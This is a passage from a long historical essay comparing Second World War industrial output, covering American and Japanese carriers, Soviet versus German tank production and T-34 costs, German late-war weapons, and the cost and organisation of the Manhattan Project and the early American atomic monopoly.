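The American carriers total 17, matching Gropman's count, and each could carry about 100 aircraft. Japan's were mostly smaller, and the two from 1942 were converted liners. The United States also built over 80 smaller carriers, including nine that entered service in 1943 and were fast enough to sail with the main fleet. The navy had ordered most of the large carriers in 1940, before the country was at war, so they too arrived about three years after the decision to build them.

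The fleets fought their next big carrier battle in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, when the Americans had 15 carriers and the Japanese had nine. Japan lost three carriers and several hundred aircraft, while the United States lost no carriers. Japan commissioned four more large carriers later that year, but it had few trained pilots left to fly from them. An American submarine sank the biggest, the *Shinano*, ten days after it entered service.

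Japan mobilised its industry, but the United States outproduced it. Japanese aircraft production more than tripled between 1942 and 1944, but American production also tripled, from a base four times as high. Although many American aircraft went to Europe, enough remained to defeat Japan. By 1943, the US Navy's air force in the Pacific was about as large as the entire German air force.

### Air and sea power or land armies

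That comparison comes from the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien, whose *How the War Was Won* (2015) argues that production of ships and aircraft, and the destruction of the enemy's, decided the whole war. In the usual account the Soviet army broke Germany in the great land battles of the east. O'Brien looks at where the great powers put their factories to work. Harrison, reviewing the book in *World War II* (2015), sets the shares side by side and adds a Soviet figure. Air and naval weapons took 83% of munitions production in Japan, 74% in the United States, 65% in both Germany and Britain, and 33% in the Soviet Union. (The British share counts workers and the others count value, and all date from 1943 or 1944.)

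Fitzgerald-Black, in *#BookReview*, reports that the tanks and other armoured vehicles Germany lost at Kursk amounted to 0.2% of its arms production for 1943. Those it lost at El Alamein, the British victory in Egypt, amounted to 0.1% of production for 1942. O'Brien argues that bombing and blockade did more damage than such battles because they destroyed weapons before they could be used in combat. Sinking an ore carrier deprived factories of steel. Bombers could destroy aircraft on the assembly line, and more aircraft were lost on the way to the front. O'Brien treats Midway as a near exception because Japan needed years to replace the four carriers it lost there.

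Harrison, who had earlier argued for the importance of the eastern front, accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien goes too far. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad, along with 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns. Factories can replace the tanks in a few months, but not the men. Armies also take and hold territory, which the Axis powers had gone to war to get and which every airfield and factory needs. Harrison adds that the war in the air and at sea would have become far harder to win if the Soviet Union had lost.

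Harrison's other reply is economic. A government that wants the most fighting power for its money will shift spending from tanks to aircraft until the last dollar spent on each adds the same fighting power. If every country did this, no one weapon or theatre was decisive, and the war "was decided everywhere at once". This assumes that wartime governments spent efficiently, though they often learned by trial and error. Even without that assumption, O'Brien's argument is weak because a share of spending measures what a campaign cost, not what it achieved. O'Brien is right that most German and Japanese industrial effort went into fighting the western Allies, but the eastern front looks like a sideshow only if one counts equipment and leaves out most of the people.

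### The quality inside the totals

Harrison understates the quality of American weapons in writing that the Allies could make more guns, ships and aircraft than the Axis but not better ones. Harrison's table of weapons lists the American P-51B Mustang with a top speed of 700 kilometres an hour and a range of 3,600 kilometres. The two main German fighters reached about 630 kilometres an hour and had ranges of 820 and 840 kilometres. The Mustang's range probably includes external fuel tanks, but such range let fighters escort American bombers to Berlin and back in 1944. The German air force had to fight them, and lost experienced pilots faster than it could train new ones. German aircraft production reached its wartime peak that same year, which is a good reason to distrust aircraft counts as a measure of air power.

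At sea, American radar gave warning of attacks and let controllers direct fighters towards the attackers. From 1943 the navy also had the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in a shell's nose that made the shell burst near an aircraft. Gunners no longer had to score a direct hit or time the explosion correctly. A count of shells doesn't reflect this improvement. But the fuze is an example of mass as well as quality, because American factories made more than 20 million of them.

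Whether American war production is an example of mass or quality also depends on whether one counts weapons or soldiers. In 1942 the United States produced $5,400 worth of munitions for each person in its armed forces, and Germany produced $900 worth. Some of that gap reflects the American preference for ships and aircraft, which are expensive. Still, a soldier with a radio, a truck and plenty of artillery behind him achieves more than one without them, so the large output of weapons looks like an advantage in quality when measured per soldier.

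The United States had both the numbers and, by 1944, much of the better equipment in the air and at sea, and no one has found a reliable way to separate the effects of the two. The ground war in western Europe is better evidence for the effect of mass alone. The standard American tank, the Sherman, weighed 34 tons and fired its shells at about 620 metres a second. Germany's Panther weighed 45 tons and fired at 925 metres a second or more, which let it pierce thicker armour from further away. The western Allies beat it with many more tanks, but they also had well-supplied infantry and control of the air.

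## The Soviet Union against Germany, 1941–1945

Between 1941 and 1943 the Soviet Union made more tanks, guns and aircraft than Germany, although it was a much poorer country. By Harrison's figures for 1938, the two had almost the same GDP, but the Soviet Union had well over twice as many people, so its income per head was about 40% of Germany's. On Beckley's index, Germany was ahead by 2.3 to one. The eastern front is therefore a better test of mass than the Pacific war, where the United States was both larger and richer than Japan.

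Germany's invasion in June 1941 widened the gap between the two economies. At its furthest advance, in 1942, Germany held land where more than a third of the Soviet population had lived in 1938. Soviet GDP fell by 34% between 1940 and 1942, while Germany's rose by 8%. Harrison's text gives the Soviet Union a narrow lead from 1943, but the corrected table shows it behind Germany in every year from 1941 to 1944. Germany also took 30 to 40% of the national product of occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway, though far less from the poor farming regions of the east.

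### Moving the factories and feeding the towns

On the third day of the war, Stalin ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved east from Mariupol, in Ukraine. By the end of the year, more than 1,500 enterprises had followed (Harrison 2008, *Industry and the Economy*). The evacuation may have involved an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. Nearly half the factories went to the Urals, the mountains 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow.

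The most important tank plant, Factory No. 183, moved from Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil. According to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*, only 10% of its workers and 20% of its engineers went with the machines. Parts of the new plant had no roof at first, in temperatures as low as −40°C, and women and children did much of the work. The plant still finished 25 tanks in December 1941. Other factories did worse, and some were still idle a year later because they had no workers.

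The military share of Soviet output rose from 17% in 1940 to 61% in 1942, a shift of 44 percentage points. No other great power shifted as much in two years, and Germany's fastest shift was 29 points. Poor countries usually can't make such a shift. Russia had tried in the First World War and collapsed when its farmers stopped feeding the towns. Chinese farmers also stopped feeding the towns after 1937.

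Stalin had prepared for this problem by forcing peasants onto collective farms from 1930, where the state took its share of the harvest before they could eat. Millions starved. When war came, the same system kept food moving to soldiers and arms workers. People went hungry almost everywhere, but the only city to suffer famine was Leningrad, which the Germans had besieged. Harrison treats Stalin's command economy as the exception to the rule, in both world wars, that richer countries put more of their resources into the fighting.

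The war effort nearly destroyed the economy. By 1942 total consumption was half its 1940 level, and the country was no longer replacing worn-out machines and buildings. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, reports that by 1943 food prices on the farmers' markets were ten times the pre-war level. Soviet soldiers were dying at a rate of 9,000 a day in 1942. Harrison doubts that the war effort could have lasted more than a few months longer without the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and more help from abroad.

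Mobilisation can't explain why the Soviet Union made more weapons than Germany. In 1942 the Soviet Union devoted 61% of a GDP of $274 billion to the war, or about $167 billion. Germany devoted 63% of $417 billion, or about $263 billion. Germany therefore spent over 50% more but made a quarter as many tanks.

### Fewer models and longer runs

The table gives output in thousands, from Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000).

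| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| German tanks and self-propelled guns | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Soviet guns | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |
| German guns | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| German combat aircraft | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |

These counts slightly overstate the Soviet advantage, because Germany put a much larger share of its arms production into aircraft and ships, so the Soviet lead looks largest in tanks. Goldsmith's estimates for all munitions put Soviet output 35% above Germany's in 1942 but only 6% above it over 1942–44 as a whole. The timing mattered more than the total. Soviet war production was within 5% of its peak by the end of 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, while Germany's did not level off until 18 months later.

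Harrison concludes by elimination that the cause was mass production. The two countries had about the same number of industrial workers before the war, and a Soviet worker produced less, perhaps 40% as much as a German. Both had spent heavily on preparing for war. Forced labour helped Germany more. Foreign workers and prisoners made up a third of its munitions workforce by 1944, while only 68,000 of the 853,000 workers whom the Soviet state moved into the defence industry in 1942 were forced labourers. Harrison could have overlooked another cause, but direct evidence also supports mass production.

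In January 1944 Germany was making 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle to the Soviet Union's six, 26 types of artillery piece to five, and 42 types of aircraft to 18. The German army and air force wanted a special weapon for each task and kept asking for improvements. Soviet commanders would accept a less refined weapon if they could have more of it. Soviet industry had also spent the 1930s forcing its engineers to stop adjusting designs and to make interchangeable parts. Many of the nearly 30,000 tanks it built in that decade were useless by 1941, but it still had the experience of building them.

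The best example is the T-34, a 31-ton medium tank that entered production in 1940. Tank Archives' *t 34 prices* (2018) reproduces the prices that the T-34 historians Makarov and Zheltov compiled for each factory. The 1944 column is for the T-34-85, a version with a larger gun.

| Cost in roubles | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory No. 183 | 433,100 | 251,900 | 162,100 | 136,600 | 142,100 |
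| Factory No. 112 | – | 286,400 | 209,700 | 179,300 | 174,900 |
| Factory No. 174 | – | – | 312,700 | 210,800 | 177,800 |

The cost of a tank at Factory No. 183 fell by more than two-thirds in three years. Each plant seems to have had to learn for itself, because a tank cost more at Factory No. 174 in 1942 than it had at Factory No. 183 in 1941. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the commissar in charge of tank production, complained about gaps between factories in a January 1942 order, translated in Tank Archives' *Man Hours* (2019). The same diesel engine took 600 hours to make at one factory, 1,800 at another and 2,700 at a third. Malyshev told the slow factories to copy the fast ones, and warned managers who met their targets by asking for more workers and tools.

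Much of the saving came from removing parts. Military Review's *T-34* reports that engineers simplified 770 parts and eliminated 5,641, and cut the machining of each hull from 260 hours to 80. Factories mostly refused any change that did not make the tank simpler or cheaper, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. But the design still changed. The T-34-85 had a much better gun and a roomier turret, and it cost Factory No. 183 only 4% more than the old model because the rest of the tank was nearly the same.

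Productivity rose across the Soviet arms industry. Harrison's upper estimate, in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* (1989), is that output per munitions worker in 1944 was 2.4 times the 1940 level. Part of the increase came from longer working hours. The estimate doesn't account for changes in the quality of military products, which generally improved during the war.

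Soviet planners also accepted that a tank would not last long. Few T-34s survived many months at the front in 1942, so building an engine to run for years would have been wasted effort. But they took this too far at first. A T-34 sent to the United States for testing in 1942 broke down for good after 343 kilometres because its air filter let dust into the engine. In June 1943 fewer than one in ten new T-34s could complete a 330-kilometre test run, but by early 1944 about four in five could.

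### T-34s, Panthers and Tigers

When Germany invaded, the T-34 was better armed and armoured than any German tank, and most German anti-tank guns struggled to stop it. Germany gave its existing Panzer IV a longer gun and designed two heavier tanks, the Tiger and the Panther. The table combines Harrison's technical data with the usual rounded figures for wartime output and price. The prices leave out guns and radios.

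| | T-34 | Panzer IV | Panther | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (tons) | 31 | 24 | 45 | 55 |
| Gun calibre (mm) | 76 | 75 | 75 | 88 |
| Thickest armour (mm) | 52 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Range (km) | 300 | 200 | 177 | 100 |
| Number built | over 50,000 | 8,500 | 6,000 | 1,350 |
| Price (marks) | – | 103,000 | 117,000 | 251,000 |

The Panther had twice the Panzer IV's armour and cost only 14% more, but Germany rushed it into service. About 200 Panthers went to Kursk in July 1943, and within a week mines, enemy fire and breakdowns had left about ten fit to fight. Later Panthers were more reliable, though the gears that drove the tracks stayed weak. Tigers were so heavy that crews often had to blow up damaged ones they couldn't tow away.

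To repay its cost, a Tiger had to destroy between two and five T-34s before the Germans lost it. This range is rough because the Soviet state set its own prices, so marks and roubles had no real exchange rate. A Tiger equals 1.8 T-34s by weight and 4.7 by price. With its gun and radio, a Tiger cost about 300,000 marks, or $120,000 at the official rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. A T-34 from Factory No. 183 cost about $25,800 in 1943, at 5.3 roubles to the dollar.

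German heavy-tank battalions claimed to have destroyed nearly six enemy tanks for every Tiger lost to any cause. Crews overclaimed, and German intelligence officers often cut such figures in half. Halving this one gives about three enemy tanks per Tiger, so the Tiger probably came close to destroying enough enemy tanks to match its own cost.

The harder comparison is with the Panzer IVs that Germany could have built instead, at 2.4 for the price of one Tiger. Lanchester's square law suits tanks because they mostly fire at targets they can see. Under that law, a Tiger had to be 2.4 squared, or nearly six, times as effective as a Panzer IV to justify its price, which it could just achieve by destroying enemies 2.4 times as fast and withstanding 2.4 times as much damage. In open country with a good crew, it may well have managed that. It also needed one crew where the Panzer IVs needed two or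 three, which mattered to an army short of trained men and fuel. But 1,350 Tigers could not cover a front well over 1,000 kilometres long, and the Red Army could attack where there were none.

Tigers and Panthers were also a minority of German tanks, and anti-tank guns and mines destroyed many of the T-34s. Over the whole war the Red Army lost about 96,500 tanks and self-propelled guns. It lost roughly seven for every one the Germans lost in 1941, and three or four for every one in 1943 and 1944. In 1943 it lost about 23,500, almost as many as Soviet factories built that year.

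Those ratios make the contest look much closer than the factory totals do. Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union produced 3.3 tanks for each one Germany could spare for the east between 1942 and 1944. If the Red Army also lost about that many tanks for each German tank lost, German quality was roughly offsetting Soviet numbers. The German army could not sustain this once it was retreating. A damaged tank usually ends up with whichever side holds the ground, so from late 1943 Soviet workshops recovered many T-34s while the Germans abandoned tanks they could have repaired.

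### Did Germany have to choose quality?

Harrison argues that Germany, a medium-sized industrial power, was too small to outproduce its enemies but advanced enough to make good weapons of nearly every kind. Its leaders therefore chose quality, seeing better weapons and soldiers as a substitute for economic size. In Harrison's view, this almost worked in 1941 and then postponed Germany's defeat for years.

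The Soviet victory depended on numbers, but also on a good tank and an improving army. The T-34 forced the Germans to innovate, and the Panther and Tiger then forced Soviet designers to respond. The Red Army also became better at fighting. It outnumbered the Germans in the east by about 1.5 to one in 1942 and 1.4 to one in 1943, yet it was already winning, while the western Allies waited for a lead of about three to one.

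Harrison's claim that Germany could not compete on volume is right for the Allies as a group but much less convincing for the Soviet Union alone, and Harrison's later work on mass production is evidence against it. In *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison (2020), the historian Richard Overy notes that after the 1941 invasion Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than the Soviet Union. Overy blames low German output on poor planning and on officers who kept changing designs. In 1944, after the armaments minister Albert Speer had cut the number of models, Germany, despite heavy bombing, made more guns and aircraft than the Soviet Union.

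The economic historian Adam Tooze disagrees. He argues that Germany was short of materials and that output rose after 1942 because of earlier investment and workers' growing experience. The productivity figures fit parts of both accounts. Output per German munitions worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, then more than doubled by 1944. Bad management could explain the fall, but so could taking on masses of new workers, as American factories did. Overy is more convincing on the number of models, because Speer's cuts show that Germany could have made fewer types earlier. The preference for quality was therefore partly a habit of the armed forces that Germany could have broken sooner.

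### Allied aid, the western fronts and Soviet losses

Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States, which were both supplying the Soviet Union. Harrison puts foreign aid at about 5% of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10% in 1943 and 1944. Most of it came from the United States under Lend-Lease, the programme that gave war supplies to allies.

Allied aid mattered much less for weapons than for the goods that Soviet industry had neglected in order to make weapons. The western Allies sent about 12,000 tanks and 18,000 aircraft, perhaps an eighth of what Soviet factories made. The United States also sent some 400,000 trucks and jeeps, more than twice as many motor vehicles as the Soviet Union built between 1942 and 1944. It sent nearly 2,000 locomotives at a time when Soviet factories were making almost none. Foreign aluminium roughly equalled Soviet production,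 and millions of tons of American food fed the army. The Red Army also relied on American radios, field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable.

The effect of the aid is easy to underrate, because 5% is a lot to a country that has already halved its consumption. Without the trucks, the Soviet Union would have had to build more trucks and fewer tanks, or advance more slowly. But most of the aid came after the Germans had failed to take Moscow, and much of it after Stalingrad, so it probably did more to speed up the Soviet advance of 1943–45 than to prevent defeat in 1941. Harrison adds that aid only helps a country that can organise its use, as the Soviet Union could.

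German commitments elsewhere are harder to measure. Harrison assumes that 90% of German forces were in the east until 1943 and two-thirds in 1944, and that two-thirds of the ground and air weapons made in 1942–44 went there. On those assumptions, if Germany had sent everything east, the Soviet lead would have fallen from 3.3:1 to 2.2:1 in tanks and from 2.0:1 to 1.3:1 in combat aircraft. In 1944 the lead in soldiers would have fallen from 1.9:1 to 1.3:1. The Red Army was losing three or four tanks for every one the Germans lost, so it could hardly have advanced with leads that small. O'Brien's point about the air and sea war is strongest here, because the western Allies tied down the fighters and anti-aircraft guns that the German army lacked in the east.

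The Soviet Union also accepted losses that no western government would have. About 8.7 million of its soldiers died, roughly twice the number of Germans who died fighting them, although the Soviet figure includes many prisoners whom Germany starved. Soviet manpower was more limited during the worst part of the war than is usually assumed. After the losses of 1941 and 1942, the territory still under Soviet control had only about 1.4 times the population of Germany and Austria, based on 1938 figures and not counting refugees. The Red Army kept replacing its dead partly by conscripting men from the territory it recaptured.

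Coercion helped hold the Soviet war effort together. Stalin had officers shot for retreating and civilians shot for defeatism, and punished the families of soldiers who surrendered. Harrison thinks these threats mattered most in the first months, when many people in Ukraine and the Baltic states hoped that German rule might be milder than Stalin's. As people learned that Germany meant to enslave or kill them, they had a stronger reason than fear of their own police to fight and to put up with hunger and 12-hour shifts.

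## German late-war weapons and the American atomic bomb

Tigers and Panthers were better versions of a weapon every army had. In 1944 Germany also introduced weapons that no enemy could match, and its propaganda promised they would turn the war around. Three of the most advanced were the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile; the Me 262, the first jet fighter in service; and the Type XXI, a submarine designed to stay underwater for almost its whole voyage. None of them changed the outcome. Meanwhile, the United States was building the atomic bomb, which no other country had until 1949.

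### Missiles, jets and submarines

The V-2 figures in the table come from Harrison and from Neufeld's *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (2020). The other figures are the usual rounded estimates.

| | V-2 | Me 262 | Type XXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Too fast to shoot down | About 170 km/h faster than a Mustang | Twice as fast underwater as earlier submarines |
| First used in war | September 1944 | July 1944 | Spring 1945 |
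| Number built | At most 6,000 | About 1,400 | About 120 |
| Number that saw action | About 3,000 | Perhaps 300 | 2 |

The V-2 carried a ton of explosive about 300 kilometres and came down faster than sound. It was so inaccurate that its crews could aim only at a large city, and many missiles failed in flight or exploded in open country. Each early V-2 cost about 100,000 marks, roughly the price of a Panzer IV tank, and flew once. Neufeld puts the cost at ten times or more that of the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft that Germany also fired at London. At that ratio, the 3,000 V-2s cost as much as 30,000 V-1s, more than the 22,000 Germany launched. The V-2s' warheads weighed about 3,000 tons in total, whereas British bombers dropped nearly 9,000 tons of bombs on Duisburg in less than a day in October 1944.

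The V-1 disrupted the Allies more than the V-2 did, partly because they could shoot it down. Britain reorganised its anti-aircraft defences against the V-1, and Allied bombers attacked launch sites in France. The Allies spent less on defending against the V-2 because nothing could stop it in flight.

According to the National WWII Museum, Germany rushed the V-2 into production in 1943, after the eastern front had taken many skilled workers from the factories. Prisoners replaced them, mostly in the Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels under the Harz Mountains. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons* reports that about 60,000 prisoners worked on the V-1 and V-2 and 20,000 of them died. V-2 attacks killed perhaps 5,000 to 9,000 people.

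The Me 262 was a more useful weapon, but its engines needed an overhaul every few flying hours. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, so engineers made many of the engine's hottest parts from ordinary steel with an aluminium coating. An engine built this way took about 375 hours of labour, compared with 1,400 for a large piston engine, but it wore out after 10 to 25 hours in the air. The new weapons also competed with each other for factory space that bombers could not reach. Smithsonian magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) describes how jet-engine production took one half of the Mittelwerk tunnels and squeezed V-2 assembly into the other.

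Germany was also running out of fuel and pilots. In May 1944 American bombers began attacking the plants that made petrol from coal, and by September these plants' monthly output of aviation fuel had fallen from 175,000 tons to 5,000. Jets could burn a cruder fuel, but student pilots trained on piston aircraft, which needed aviation fuel. By then a new German fighter pilot went into combat with little more than 100 hours of flying, about a third as many as an American.

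On 18 March 1945, 37 Me 262s attacked a force of 1,221 American bombers and 632 escorting fighters. They shot down 12 bombers and one fighter and lost three jets. Destroying about four aircraft for each jet lost was an excellent result, but the Americans lost only 1% of their bombers. Under Lanchester's square law, each of the 37 jets would have to be nearly 300 times as effective as an American fighter to meet the 632 escorts on even terms.

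The Type XXI submarine could reach 17 knots underwater, faster than many convoy escorts, and a snorkel let it recharge its batteries without surfacing. Each boat cost about 5.75 million marks, so the whole class cost as much as 2,700 Tigers, twice the number Germany built. To speed up production, inland steel firms made the hulls in eight sections and sent them by canal to the shipyards. Many of these firms had never built a submarine, and their first sections fitted badly. Bombers then damaged the canals and yards, and mines in the Baltic disrupted the crews' training. Two boats left on combat patrols in the last days of the war, and neither sank a ship. The Type XXI is an extreme example of the weapons O'Brien describes as lost before they could be used in combat.

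After the war, German generals blamed Hitler for holding these weapons back until it was too late. Neufeld argues that the weapons came too early, before engineers had reliable jet engines or accurate guidance. His argument is convincing for the V-2 and for the Me 262, whose engine was not ready for mass production until mid-1944. It fits the Type XXI submarine less well, because the boat mostly combined a better hull with more batteries, and Germany could probably have built it sooner. A hundred of them in the Atlantic in 1943 would have seriously threatened Allied shipping. But Germany did not start designing the boat until 1943, after its older submarines had started to lose.

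### Two materials for a bomb

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to split more atoms. American scientists knew of two candidates. One was uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but about 1% heavier, so a factory has to separate the two by weight. The other was plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium can be separated chemically from the uranium, but no one had yet built a reactor, and the used fuel would be dangerously radioactive.

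In May 1942 the scientists in charge compared four methods, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), they found no clear favourite and so recommended all four. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took over the project that September, believed time mattered more than money. In November the project dropped the centrifuge method and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without first testing them in pilot plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin work on plutonium production on 1 December. The physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first controlled chain reaction the next day, in a reactor that produced half a watt.

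The largest uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. One of them, Y-12, sent electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The field bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so they landed in a different collector from the heavier ones. The magnets needed a lot of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. The first set of magnets short-circuited in late 1943, and the first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

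The other big plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. The most that one barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is the square root of the ratio of the two molecules' weights:

√(352 ÷ 349) = 1.0043

Each pass through a barrier enriches the uranium gas by 0.43%, so the gas has to go through again and again. Even a perfect plant would need about 1,660 stages to turn natural uranium into material that is 90% uranium-235. K-25's main building was U-shaped and half a mile long, and construction began before anyone could make a working barrier.

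Neither K-25 nor Y-12 alone could enrich enough uranium in time. In the summer of 1944 Groves added a third plant, S-50, which used a method the navy had developed independently. He gave the contractor 90 days to bring 2,142 separating columns into operation; the navy's own plant had 100 columns. By 1945 S-50 was enriching the uranium slightly, K-25 was enriching it further, and Y-12 was completing the enrichment.

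The plutonium plant was at Hanford, in Washington State, on nearly half a million acres beside the Columbia River. The design for each reactor called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. Chemists had to scale up their laboratory method for extracting plutonium by a factor of about a billion. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's design laboratory in New Mexico, found that Hanford's plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They had to develop implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

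### What the project cost

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down spending to the end of 1945.

| | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12 | 478 | 25% |
| S-50 | 16 | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Raw materials, other research, overheads, heavy water | 237 | 13% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

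About 80% of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on the laboratory where the famous physicists designed the bomb. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. (The figure of $2.2 billion that Gosling gives for the end of the war seems to include spending in 1946.)

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Many quit or lost their jobs, and about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left each month. Given this turnover, Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945.

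Oak Ridge used a large amount of electricity, but writers often exaggerate it. Gosling repeats a claim that the site consumed one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records and found a peak of about 200 million kilowatt-hours a month, or 0.9% of the 22.7 billion the country was generating. Reed suspects that the original source meant one-seventh of the capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier.

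### Why only the United States could try every route

Building several plants raises the chance that at least one will work in time. If, for illustration, each of three methods has an independent 50% chance of working by the summer of 1945, a country that tries all three has an 87.5% chance of a bomb (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50% for a country that tries one, but it pays for three plants. The real odds may have been worse, since DuPont thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945.

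The United States could not have saved the money by relying on experts to pick the best method. In late 1942 a review committee ranked K-25's method first and doubted that Y-12's could produce a useful amount of enriched uranium. K-25 then fell far behind, and Y-12 produced the final material for the Hiroshima bomb. If the United States had backed only the committee's first choice, it would probably not have had a uranium bomb by August 1945.

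Such insurance takes a much smaller share of a large economy's resources. The project's monthly accounts, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944. By Goldsmith's estimates, that equalled 2% of American munitions production that year, and would have equalled 6% of Germany's, 8% of Britain and Canada's, and 16% of Japan's. Britain did important early theoretical work but could not spare the resources for a full programme, so it sent its scientists to join the American one. Japan's project lost priority as shortages worsened.

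Germany is the hard case because it had the money for a technological leap. Common estimates put the cost of the V-weapons at about $500 million. Germany's economy was less than a third the size of America's, so this was nearly as large a share of its economy as the Manhattan Project was of America's. For that sum Germany could in principle have built a plutonium plant like Hanford. But it would have had to choose plutonium at the start, before failures elsewhere made that choice look good, and to protect the reactors from bombers. Neufeld thinks Allied bombing made large uranium plants very unlikely. In 1942 German officials judged that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and their programme never got beyond the laboratory.

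So the atomic bomb required industrial mass, along with refugee physicists, British calculations and two oceans that kept the plants safe. Because American production was also winning the conventional war, the bomb could arrive after Germany's surrender and still be in time to use against Japan.

### What the monopoly obtained

Historians dispute whether the atomic bomb, the Soviet entry into the war or the blockade made Japan surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours, and Japan offered to surrender on 10 August. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give most weight to the bomb, because it gave the emperor grounds to overrule the generals who wanted to fight on. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, because Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow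 would help them negotiate better terms. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb or the Soviet attack, since submarines, mines and conventional bombing had wrecked its shipping and cities. The emperor blamed "a new and most cruel bomb" in his address to the public, but his message to the troops two days later mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb. The blockade and conventional bombing had made defeat certain, but Japan's leaders had not accepted it. The atomic bombings and the Soviet attack then came too close together for anyone to tell whether one would have been enough.

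The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from the first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The table compares the stockpile figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

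| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

The lower figures are more reliable because they come from the government's own records, but even they overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. The early bombs were stored in parts, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. Few people knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the country's main atomic energy law, complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the United States had five bombs, 50 or 500.

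The American atomic monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments there between 1945 and 1948, ending with a communist coup in Czechoslovakia. Stalin also rejected international control of atomic energy despite the monopoly. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority was supervising all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused, calling the plan a trick to preserve the monopoly.

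In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry atomic weapons. The western Allies broke the blockade with cargo aircraft, which delivered over two million tons of supplies before Stalin gave up in May 1949. The American bomb may have discouraged him from shooting the aircraft down. It may also have deterred an invasion of Western Europe while the United States was cutting its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Both claims are hard to test, because there is little evidence that Stalin intended to attack the aircraft or invade.

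A few dozen bombs would not have stopped the Soviet army in any case. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to prevent Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. Although this unique weapon could devastate cities, the United States could not use it in place of an army until it had bombs in large numbers.

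### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Washington expected. In July the Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The United States discovered the test because an air force plane near the Kamchatka Peninsula picked up radioactive dust on 3 September. A laboratory in California measured how far several substances in the dust had decayed and calculated that they had all formed at the same moment, on about 29 August.

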